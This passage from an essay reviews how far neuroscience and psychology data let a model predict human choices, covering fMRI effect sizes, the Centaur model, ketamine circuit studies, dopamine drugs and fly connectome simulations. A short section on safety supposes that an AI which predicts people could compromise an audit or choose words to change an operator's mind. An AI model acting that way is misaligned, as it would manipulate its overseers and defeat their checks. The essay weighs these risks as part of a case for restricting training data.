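Scans are also used to explain why people differ, for example by testing whether those with a stronger signal in some region take more risks. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues tested such associations in data from about 50,000 people, using measures of brain structure and of connections between regions. The typical correlation with a mental or behavioural trait was about 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. Even a correlation of 0.16 reduces uncertainty about the trait by only about 0.02 bits, roughly as much as knowing someone's sex reduces uncertainty about whether they call themselves a risk-taker.

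To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a study needs about

N ≈ 3 + (2.8/artanh r)²

people, where artanh r is nearly equal to r when r is small. That comes to about 300 people for a correlation of 0.16 and 2,200 for one of 0.06. The typical study had around 25. With so few people, sampling error alone can produce correlations of 0.5 in either direction, and journals tend to publish the large ones.

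Unreliable measurements make the problem worse. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 experiments and found that the reliability of task-based scans averaged only about 0.4, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative scores when scanned again. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.3 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.17, and the study will need 270 people instead of 85.

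Analysts also disagree about what a scan shows. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of people considering bets and asked them to test the same nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and on average a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether a hypothesis held.

These findings do not undermine all of human neuroscience. Kable and Glimcher compared each person's brain activity across many offers. Such comparisons can be reliable with a small group because stable differences between people cancel out. Prediction also improves when researchers combine signals from the whole brain instead of testing one connection at a time. In 2025 Leon Ooi and colleagues showed that scanning each person for longer can partly substitute for scanning more people, and scans of about half an hour were usually the most cost-effective.

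### Models that predict brain responses

Some researchers have scanned a handful of people for dozens of hours each. The Algonauts competition of 2025 used scans of four people who had each watched more than 60 hours of film and television, mostly the comedy series *Friends*. Entrants had to predict these people's brain activity during new films. The winner, Meta's TRIBE model, combined features from separate networks for video, sound and text. On films unlike those in the training data, its predictions correlated with the actual signals at about 0.21 on average. The correlation is low partly because a good deal of the unexplained variation is noise that no model could predict.

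Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, used a similar approach for speech and text. Their data came from 62 people in three earlier studies who listened to stories or read passages in a scanner. The researchers fed the same words to a language model, fitted a linear equation to predict brain activity from the model's internal activity, and tested it on passages they had held back.

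The researchers also made six specialised versions of each language model, either by giving it an instruction or by training it further on text about one subject, such as numbers or social life. They expected each version to do better than the other five in brain regions associated with its subject. For example, the social version should do best in regions associated with social thinking. On average, the versions ranked better than chance in their matching regions in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and 12 of these results were statistically significant. Specialising made little difference to accuracy across the whole brain. An instruction was enough to produce the effect, which suggests that a language model has already learned features related to social thinking from text.

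These systems combine two kinds of knowledge. The language model's features include a lot of mental content, since people write constantly about what they believe and want. The fitted equation describes which parts of a brain respond to which features. It doesn't predict choices by itself, so it is closer to tissue knowledge on a larger scale. Even an equation fitted to one person's brain is not an individual model in the sense used here unless a further step links brain activity to behaviour. In principle, one could predict the nucleus accumbens response to an advertisement and use that to forecast sales, but the forecast would be subject to the errors of both steps. Deleting the scans from the training data would remove the equation but not the mental content.

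### Centaur

The clearest case of a model of human decision-making learned from this tier was trained without brain scans. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what appeared on each trial, which key the person pressed and what happened next.

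They then created Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. The original 70 billion parameters stayed fixed, and the training adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. This took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues held out 10 per cent of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from any in Psych-101. The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response the person made, so lower is better.

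| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-built cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Llama typically assigned a probability of 56 per cent to a new participant's actual response, while Centaur assigned 64 per cent. The extra training therefore removed about 0.2 bits of uncertainty per response, compared with roughly 0.03 bits for the brain scans of shoppers. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

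Llama's own scores are just as important for anyone trying to build a restricted AI. Without being trained on experiments, it predicted people's behavior almost as well as the models psychologists had designed for the purpose. The comparison was somewhat unfair to those models, because each used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas psychologists would normally fit them to each person. The score of 0.98 also understates how well that model can perform, since its parameters came from a different experiment. Even so, a language model trained on enough human writing already contains a fairly good model of human choice.

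Centaur also became better than Llama at predicting brain activity, although it had not been trained on any. Binz and colleagues used each model's internal activity to predict the brain scans of 94 people, who had each made 300 choices, and the predictions from Centaur were more accurate throughout. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, caution against reading much into this. They found that other language models could match brain activity about as well without training on the task, and could come close to Centaur's predictions of behaviour on the same task when given a description of how the task worked.

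### What the critics found

The most common criticism is that Centaur learned shortcuts. People often repeat their last response or alternate between two, so a model can predict them fairly well without using information about the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed the task information and found that Centaur still beat the hand-built models. When they removed the history of choices from other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

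In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur beat the hand-built models on all four tasks when only the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when just the choices remained. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not really understand instructions.

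Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's responses, and its predictions became significantly worse in every altered condition. News coverage overstated this result. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The false instruction is also a strange test of a model built to predict people. The rest of the text still showed a participant pressing various keys, so a good model should have predicted that this person would not follow the instruction.

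The most thorough answer to the shortcut criticism comes from outside the original team. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the text in stages, across 27 experiments. They scored the models' remaining performance on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means chance. Without instructions, eight of the models averaged 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the score fell to −0.12. The choice history alone gave −0.26. These models clearly relied on what happened in the experiment, but a score below chance suggests that the odd wording also confused them, so the test probably exaggerates how much they depended on those details. It also doesn't show whether Centaur itself relies on them.

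Another criticism is that Centaur doesn't always behave like people when it has to act alone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it play a game with two options, one of which paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 rounds the odds swapped. A model that always repeats the player's last choice will predict most of a sensible player's moves, but it will never switch when it plays alone. Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike play in a different game, with an average score of 54.1 against 52.8 for people. Namazova and colleagues tested that game too and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more turns left, so it can score about the same as people while playing differently.

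Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, tested whether the AI model Centaur would behave in ways no human could. It recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a story from Science. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues add that even a perfect imitation would leave psychologists without an explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

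This objection seems right, but an opaque model can still help people find explanations. Binz and colleagues gave an example from a study in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. They used a language model to generate a possible rule, that people count the good ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in those cases people sided with the better expert against the majority. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and was simple enough to understand.

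### Prediction without explanation

Psychologists have good reason to care whether Centaur explains anything, but most of the safety concerns don't depend on whether it does. Accurately predicting the reviewer's verdict is enough to compromise an audit, and a salesperson can learn what makes customers sign without a theory of why it works.

The shortcut dispute does bear on manipulation, however, because to influence someone, a system has to predict how their choice would change if it showed or said something different. A system can predict choices accurately by knowing that people tend to repeat their last response, but this doesn't help it change the next one. If Centaur relied entirely on such habits, it would be a poor tool for manipulation. Gobet's results are less reassuring because their models responded to what people saw and won. Responding to that information is still far from choosing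 words that would change an operator's mind, which none of these experiments tested.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model needs little capacity to predict people in experiments like those in its training data. Training on Psych-101 improved the score of a model with 0.6 billion parameters by 0.203, while making the trained model more than 20 times larger improved it by only another 0.019. With somewhat more adjustable parameters, the small model matched a version of Centaur more than 100 times its size. Larger models did much better than small ones on experiments unlike those in the training data. A small AI could therefore still learn to predict people, but its knowledge of them would generalise less far.

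Centaur mostly holds human-typical parameters, in a form that is hard to read, along with whatever mental content Llama learned from text. It can adapt to a person during a session, but Psych-101 does not follow the same people across experiments. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that does. Each of their 591 participants completed games and questions from two of four categories, such as gambling or sharing money, in a session that usually took about 36 minutes. The researchers trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's behaviour in another.

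When the two tasks came from different categories, their model gained about 0.01 to 0.06 bits per choice over the best of the other models they tested, which included Centaur. Some of that gain came from having seen the tasks before, but part of it disappeared when the researchers paired people with someone else's earlier behaviour, so the model does capture individuals, though still weakly. More data is coming from Psych-201, introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), which covers 208,021 participants and includes details such as their age, nationality and answers to questionnaires.

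Collections like these are large and clearly labelled, so a developer could keep them out of a restricted AI's training data. Published papers are harder to exclude because they report the same behaviour in summary. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains on 63 psychology and management studies using synthetic participants, and draws on a dataset of experimental materials and published summary statistics. If that approach works well, an AI could learn much of a model of human behaviour from the results sections of ordinary papers.

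## How a drug's effect on one receptor reaches a choice

A drug experiment can cross all three tiers, because the drug acts on receptors and the researchers measure choices. The best-studied example is the anaesthetic ketamine, which blocks the NMDA receptor. People and monkeys can still do a task at doses well below those used for surgery. Researchers also have a fairly detailed model of the circuit between the receptor and the choice.

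### Why a slow receptor helps

Wang (2002) built this model for the moving-dots task in *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits*. One group of excitatory neurons receives more input when the dots drift left, and another receives more when they drift right. The cells in each group excite one another, so the group's activity reinforces itself. Both groups also drive a shared pool of inhibitory cells that suppresses them both, so as one group becomes more active, it increases the inhibition of the other. Eventually the cells in one group fire about 20 times a second and those in the other about 3, and the more active group determines the model's choice.

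The drift-diffusion model never forgets evidence, but in a real circuit the effect of any input fades within a fraction of a second unless something keeps it going. Wang gives a simplified equation for X, the difference in activity between the two groups:

dX/dt = (−X + wX)/τ + input

Here τ is the time the receptor's current takes to fade, and w is the strength of the self-excitation. The −X is the fading and the wX is what the circuit feeds back to itself. Together they make evidence fade with a time constant of

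τ_eff = τ/(1 − w)

For NMDA receptors, τ is about 100 milliseconds, so a w of 0.95 gives 2 seconds, which is long enough for this task. For AMPA receptors, even a generous estimate of 5 milliseconds for τ gives only 0.1 seconds at the same w, and reaching 2 seconds would require a w of 0.9975. That circuit would be fragile, because a 2 per cent drop in w would cut its memory to about 0.2 seconds, whereas the same drop would leave the NMDA circuit with about 1.4 seconds.

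Simulations of the full model, with its 2,000 spiking neurons, gave the same result. When Wang let the cells excite each other only through AMPA receptors, the circuit settled on one side almost as soon as the dots appeared. With NMDA receptors, it took about 200 milliseconds when the motion was clear and 800 when it was very weak. Monkeys take roughly 300 to 900, but that includes the time they need to see the dots and move their eyes. The circuit adds up evidence imperfectly, though. If a weak signal changed direction after about 700 milliseconds, the change made no difference, because one group of cells had usually won by then. Only a much stronger signal could reverse the choice.

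Wong and Wang later reduced the model to two variables, the NMDA activity in each group, in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (2006), which was possible because everything else in the circuit settles much faster. They too found that a version with only AMPA receptors produced decision times unlike those in experiments.

Wang's model shows that slow receptors could support decision-making, but he designed it with the monkey recordings in mind, so its resemblance to them is unsurprising. Changing the receptor and observing the effect is a better test.

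### Two ways to weaken the same receptor

Excitatory and inhibitory cells both have NMDA receptors. Lam, Borduqui and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Altered Excitation-Inhibition Balance on Decision Making*, weakened the receptors on each kind of cell in a slightly adjusted version of Wang's model. A 3 per cent cut on the inhibitory cells reduced inhibition, so one group took over before much evidence had arrived. A 2 per cent cut on the excitatory cells weakened self-excitation, so evidence faded and sometimes neither group won, in which case the model's choice was random. Lam and colleagues call the circuit with less inhibition impulsive and the one with less self-excitation indecisive.

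They could reproduce both by adding one term to the drift-diffusion model:

dx = μc dt + σ dW + λx dt

Here c is the strength of the motion, μ is how strongly it drives the total, and σ is the amount of noise. With λ at zero, this is the ordinary model, which fitted the normal circuit well. The indecisive circuit had a λ of −7.77 per second, so a piece of evidence lost almost two-thirds of its weight in 0.13 seconds. The impulsive circuit had a λ of +6.75 per second, so an early lead nearly tripled every 0.15 seconds regardless of later evidence. A change of only 2 or 3 per cent in one receptor produced these very large changes in behaviour.

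The two altered circuits lost about the same amount of accuracy on the standard task, so their error rates could not distinguish them. When Lam and colleagues weakened the receptors on both kinds of cell in proportion, accuracy hardly changed. We therefore cannot predict from this circuit whether a drug that weakens NMDA receptors would make an animal hasty, hesitant or neither unless we know which cells the drug mainly affects.

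Physiologists had conflicting evidence about whether drugs that block NMDA receptors mainly weaken inhibition or excitation. In several studies of rodents and monkeys, the drugs made neurons in the frontal cortex fire more, which suggested that the drugs had mainly weakened inhibition. But in slices of brain tissue, excitatory cells from the frontal cortex depended on NMDA receptors much more than one major class of inhibitory cell did.

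### Ketamine in two monkeys

*A circuit mechanism for decision-making biases and NMDA receptor hypofunction* (Cavanagh, Lam and colleagues, 2020) describes a behaviour that could distinguish between the two possibilities. Two monkeys watched two streams of eight bars, one on each side of a screen, and looked towards the side whose bars were taller on average, or shorter if a cue told them to. Over 29,726 trials they mostly followed the average, but they also favoured the side whose bars varied more, as people do.

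To get an index of the bias, the researchers divided the effect of variability on choice by the effect of the average. The index is 0 when there is no bias and 1 when variability counts as much as the average. The monkeys' index was 0.173.

Wang's circuit shows the same bias, although it was not designed to. Neurons barely respond to weak input, so strong evidence raises their average response more than weak evidence lowers it. Suppose a cell responds only to the part of a bar above a height of 40. Bars that are always 50 high each produce a response of 10. Bars that alternate between 30 and 70 have the same average height, but they produce responses of 0 and 30, which average 15.

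In the model, weaker receptors on excitatory cells raised the bias index and weaker receptors on inhibitory cells lowered it. Weakening the visual input, as poor eyesight might, left the index about the same. All three changes reduced accuracy.

Cavanagh and colleagues then injected the monkeys with 0.5 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram of body weight in 33 sessions, and with salt water in 30 others. For about half an hour after the ketamine, accuracy fell and the bias index rose. The monkeys also made more mistakes when the answer was obvious, as if they were sometimes guessing, but the increase in bias remained after accounting for this. Of the three changes to the model, only weakening the receptors on excitatory cells matched these results.

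The inference is indirect because the researchers did not fit the circuit model to the monkeys' choices, and ketamine reaches the whole brain and binds to other receptors as well. They describe its effect on cortical circuits as unresolved. They could not predict from the receptor and the circuit which of two opposite effects ketamine would have on behaviour, so they used the monkeys' choices to infer something about the cells.

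### Ketamine in people

In *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction* (Salvador, Arnal and colleagues, 2022), 20 volunteers received a slow infusion of ketamine on one day and saline on another, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. Two could not finish the task on ketamine, which left 18. On each trial, they saw 4, 8 or 12 tilted bars in quick succession and judged which of two overlapping categories the bars came from.

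The researchers adjusted the difficulty to keep people right about three-quarters of the time, and accuracy was nearly equal, at 76.1 per cent on ketamine and 77.9 per cent on placebo. After each answer, people could either stand by it and earn a reward if it was correct, or opt out and take a lottery with a known chance of winning. They opted out 42.9 per cent of the time on ketamine and 34.4 per cent on placebo, so the drug seems to have made them less sure of answers that were about equally good. They were just as sensitive on ketamine to how good an answer was likely to be, which suggests that they had not lost track of the task.

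Salvador and colleagues also fitted a model that separates errors in seeing the bars, combining the evidence and choosing a response. In the fitted model, the errors arose in the combining step, where the random noise was 19 per cent larger on ketamine. Electrical recordings from the scalp supported this. The brain's response to the tilt of a bar was normal, but its response to what the bar implied for the decision was weaker, especially when the bar contradicted the person's eventual answer.

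The recordings also showed that people on ketamine prepared their responses too soon. The researchers could tell which hand a person on ketamine would use almost 1.5 seconds before the response, well ahead of the signal to answer, compared with only 0.4 seconds on placebo. They propose that people on ketamine sometimes commit to an answer partway through and then disregard evidence against it. In simulations, a 5 per cent chance of committing after each bar, once the first few had appeared, reproduced the main effects.

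One result fits this explanation badly. If people commit early, the last bars should count for less, but in the volunteers' choices they did not. Salvador and colleagues suggest that ketamine also made people forget the earlier bars faster, which would hide this effect. That is possible, but their evidence for faster forgetting was borderline.

The human results also match each of Lam's altered circuits only in part. The extra uncertainty looks like the indecisive circuit, which matched the monkeys, but committing too soon looks more like the impulsive one. Predictions of the human results from the monkey experiment would probably have been partly wrong.

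### One receptor, many effects

Other experiments make a simple rule about NMDA receptors and choice look even less likely. In Suda and Uka (2022), *The NMDA receptor antagonist ketamine impairs and delays context-dependent decision making*, two monkeys switched between judging the direction of moving dots and judging their depth. Ketamine increased the influence of depth on judgements of direction, where it was irrelevant, but not the influence of direction on judgements of depth. It also delayed the monkeys' responses by about 50 milliseconds, however easy the trial was. Recordings suggested that their neurons began accumulating evidence later, rather than accumulating it more slowly.

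In *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics*, Delgado-Sallent, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report that moderate doses of ketamine made mice slower and more accurate, almost the opposite of the monkeys' loss of accuracy. In the drift-diffusion model, this appeared mainly as a higher bound. The task may explain part of the difference, since the mice watched flashes on the left and right and could answer whenever they liked, whereas Cavanagh's monkeys saw a fixed number of bars and could not improve their accuracy by waiting for more. The doses per kilogram were also 60 to 100 times higher in the mice, although doses don't translate directly between species.

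But mice can also speed up when a drug blocks these receptors. *16p11.2 duplication and NMDA receptor antagonism have distinct impacts on reward learning* reports that a different blocker, MK-801, made them choose faster and earn less reward in a task where the better option kept changing. *Therapeutic doses of ketamine acutely attenuate the aversive effect of losses* found that ketamine weakened three monkeys' usual tendency to switch after losing a token in a game. In *Ketamine promotes strategic and efficient approach-avoidance conflict resolution*, 34 people had to leave a safe zone to collect tokens, and ketamine made them quicker both to leave and to return.

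### What a published chain gives away

One could object that these experiments change what a reader can infer from a fact about a receptor. On its own, the fact that a compound blocks NMDA receptors has no bearing on how people decide, but someone who has read Salvador's paper can use it to predict that a person given the compound will back out of more decisions. Each published link between the tiers could therefore turn some knowledge about tissue into part of a model of human decision-making.

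This is right in principle, but the information gained is small. If half the trials are on ketamine and half on placebo, knowing which one the person received removes only about 0.0055 bits of uncertainty about whether they will opt out, less than a fifth of what the brain scans of shoppers provided. The other experiments also suggest that applying the result to a different task would be risky.

A more serious worry is that a learner with the circuit model needs very little behavioural data. Lam and colleagues narrowed the likely effects of weaker receptors to a few possibilities, and one sentence reporting that ketamine raised the monkeys' bias is enough to favour one of them. Developers who wanted to remove behaviour from a restricted AI's training data would have to catch sentences like that, many of which are in papers with a receptor's name in the title. This particular sentence is fairly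 harmless, since it concerns how monkeys judge bars on a screen, but drugs that act on dopamine have produced effects that bear much more closely on what people want.

### Dopamine drugs and learning from reward

The brain converts the drug L-DOPA into dopamine, while the antipsychotic haloperidol blocks dopamine receptors. If dopamine carries the reward prediction error, people should learn more from rewards on L-DOPA than on haloperidol. In 2006 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues tested this in healthy volunteers, who had to learn which of two symbols paid £1 on 80 per cent of trials and which paid it on 20 per cent. People on L-DOPA won about £67 on average, compared with £61 for people on haloperidol. The drugs made no clear difference with other pairs of symbols, where people could lose money.

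Brain scans showed larger prediction-error signals in the striatum on L-DOPA than on haloperidol. From the size of these signals, Pessiglione and colleagues estimated that a £1 reward counted in the learning rule as £1.29 on L-DOPA and £0.71 on haloperidol. Once people have learned the odds, the values of the two symbols differ by 0.6 times the effective reward, or about 0.77 on L-DOPA and 0.43 on haloperidol. Under the choice rule used earlier for mice, with a β of 3, people would pick the better symbol 91 per cent of the time on L-DOPA and 78 per cent on haloperidol.

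Here the theory correctly predicted the direction of a drug's effect on human choices, which the NMDA circuit could not do for ketamine. But the theory's explanation of the effect may still be wrong. In 2012 Tamara Shiner and colleagues studied people with Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine-producing cells, on and off their medication. Taking the medication during learning made no difference, but patients did better if they were on it later, when they had to use what they had learned.

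### Gambling in Parkinson's patients

Doctors treat the movement problems of Parkinson's disease with L-DOPA or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Around 2000, neurologists began to describe patients on these drugs who had started to gamble heavily. In 2003 Erika Driver-Dunckley and colleagues searched the records of 1,884 patients and found nine with serious gambling problems, all of whom were taking an agonist.

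Nine is very few, but people rarely volunteer this sort of information to a neurologist. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of four compulsive behaviours in 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found problem gambling in 5.0 per cent, compulsive buying in 5.7 per cent, binge eating in 4.3 per cent and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5 per cent. Some patients had more than one. Among patients on an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one, compared with 6.9 per cent of the rest.

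These figures describe patients at one point in time, and the risk over several years is higher. In 2018 Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues reported on 411 French patients followed for an average of about three years. They estimated that 51.5 per cent of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop such a problem within five years, against 12.4 per cent of those who never had. The 12.4 per cent estimate is very uncertain because only 55 patients had never taken an agonist.

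Neither study assigned the drugs at random, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these problems anyway. Even so, the drugs very likely cause much of the difference. Corvol and colleagues found that the problems gradually cleared up after patients stopped taking agonists. Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2013 that newly diagnosed patients who had not yet started treatment had no more of these symptoms than healthy people.

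Nobody predicted the gambling from the drug's effect on the receptor, although pharmacologists already knew that pramipexole, one of the most widely used dopamine agonists, binds strongly to the D3 receptor, which is common in parts of the striatum involved in reward. That binding is consistent with gambling, but it would have been just as consistent with better mood or more enjoyment of food. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues used a circuit model to predict that medicated patients would learn more from good outcomes and less from bad ones, and experiments with patients supported the prediction. This could help explain why someone keeps betting after a run of losses. However, the prediction came after the first reports of gambling, and it doesn't explain why one patient gambles while another shops.

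The link is still weak as a predictor for individuals. Knowing whether one of the 3,090 patients took an agonist removes only about 0.015 bits of uncertainty about whether that patient had any of the four problems. The link is also very easy to find, because the official prescribing information for pramipexole both warns doctors about gambling, spending and sexual urges and describes the receptors the drug acts on. An AI trained on drug labels to learn pharmacology would learn the link without reading any psychology.

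## Whether behaviour can be worked out from cells and wiring

Pharmacologists knew which receptors pramipexole binds to, but nobody foresaw the gambling. Perhaps they had too little data about the rest of the brain. With a complete record of a person's neurons and synapses, and enough computing power, one might be able to calculate what that person would do. If so, an AI trained only on cellular data could work out human behaviour for itself, and keeping psychology out of its training data would achieve very little.

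Researchers are trying to work out the behaviour of small animals from their cells and wiring. They usually start from a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, they cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice with an electron microscope and trace every cell from one slice to the next. The map shows which cells connect and at how many points. It gives only indirect clues to how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, and almost no clues to which ion channels each cell has.

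A model built from parts takes such a map, adds equations for the neurons and synapses, and computes what the network does. Other models are trained on recordings of brain activity, sometimes without any wiring data. They can predict well, but they don't show that behaviour follows from cells, because the cells' activity was in their training data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between emulation, which reproduces the causes at work inside a brain, and simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up.

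### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. John White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after about 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed images. If wiring were enough to predict behaviour, this worm's behaviour should be the easiest to predict.

The map has helped a lot with individual circuits. A researcher studying how a touch on the head makes the worm back away can see which cells might carry the signal, then destroy those cells one at a time to find out which matter. Predicting the whole animal's behaviour has gone much less well. OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011, aims to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its simulated worm can crawl but can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek out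 a preferred temperature or learn, all of which real worms do. The modellers had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's channels and had to estimate the rest from related channels in other species.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the wiring diagram more directly. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and tracked calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, in the other neurons of the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible total. They then used the connectome to predict how strongly each neuron would respond, counting indirect as well as direct routes. Neurons with a large predicted response tended to respond more, but overall the predictions had an R² below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Agreement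 was still poor after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of the connections to fit their own measurements.

Missing connection strengths therefore can't explain all of the mismatch. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and can act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. The connectome predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that have trouble releasing these molecules. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the experiment, since the researchers kept the worms still and the genetic changes had made them less active than normal.

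Models trained on recordings avoid this difficulty because they don't have to represent how one neuron affects another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe networks that Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained on neural activity from 284 worms. These networks could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) models the worm's movements from recorded neural activity. Both approaches need recordings from living worms, so neither could start from a dead worm and its wiring diagram.

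### Predicting a fly from its connectome

The fruit fly has over 500 times as many neurons as the worm, but attempts to model its brain from the wiring have been more encouraging. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a connectome of the adult brain into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron's voltage drifts towards −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires if its voltage reaches −45. When it fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each target in proportion to the number of synapses between them. With the published settings, a resting neuron needs simultaneous input through roughly 160 excitatory synapses to fire. The researchers took nearly all these settings from earlier work, leaving one free, the strength of a single synapse.

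The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether MN9 fired. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. It fired in every simulation at one standard level of stimulation, but in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths.

The researchers also used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a living fly extend its proboscis when activated with light. The model predicted that 11 would, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95, 4 did. The model was therefore right 95 per cent of the time, although always predicting no movement would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Its predictions removed about half of the uncertainty about which types would cause the movement (0.29 of 0.56 bits). Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding these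 106. One correct prediction was that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to food.

The model treats all neurons as identical and leaves out hunger, neuropeptides and direct electrical connections between cells. It also assumes that every neuron is silent until something activates it, so it predictably misses cases where a neuron in a living fly starts a movement by switching off another neuron that was holding the movement back. Decades of experiments had already shown which cells detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis. Without that knowledge, the same calculation would have produced a list of active cells and no obvious prediction about eating.

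Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt with the missing cell properties differently. Their model of the fly's motion-detecting circuits had 45,669 neurons of 64 types, and the connectome reduced the number of unknown settings from well over a million to 734. They found those values by training the network to estimate movement in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity. They then compared the trained models with 26 earlier studies of real fly neurons. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, which experiments had already established. Networks with the correct wiring and random settings also did well on that test, but they were poor at predicting which cells respond to movement in a particular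 direction. Networks trained on the task with only coarse wiring data also did badly.

The wiring was therefore informative mainly when combined with knowledge of what the circuit is for. In fly vision, that knowledge includes nothing about people. For the circuits behind human decisions, it would be a description of what people are trying to achieve, so anyone who fitted a human connectome this way would be supplying part of a model of human decision-making at the start.

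### Flies in simulated bodies

In 2026 several groups connected fly connectomes to simulated bodies. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Shiu also worked on this project, which uses the 2024 brain model. But the company chose by hand how the activity of a few neurons would affect the body, and the walking came from controllers trained to imitate real flies. The fly's visual neurons were active but had little effect on what it did. Eon Systems acknowledges that the demonstration doesn't prove structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. The model in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) depends even more on training, because it uses the connectome as the layout of a network that then learns to control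 the body.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious claim in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a wiring map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and did not train the network. Their simulated fly found its way around obstacles to 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they rewired the network at random but kept the number of connections for each neuron the same, it reached only 18 per cent. This looks like strong evidence that the fly's actual wiring can produce navigation.

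Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and found a different explanation. The link between network and body included a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with more odour, which turned the fly towards the source. The network set the strength of this rule through a single number, the valence, which represents how attractive the odour is. Muñoz Arias ran the rebuilt fly with the valence the network computed, then with the valence fixed at 1. The table shows the average number of sources reached out of 32.

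| Valence | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Main odour-learning region disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed by the network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Set to 1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

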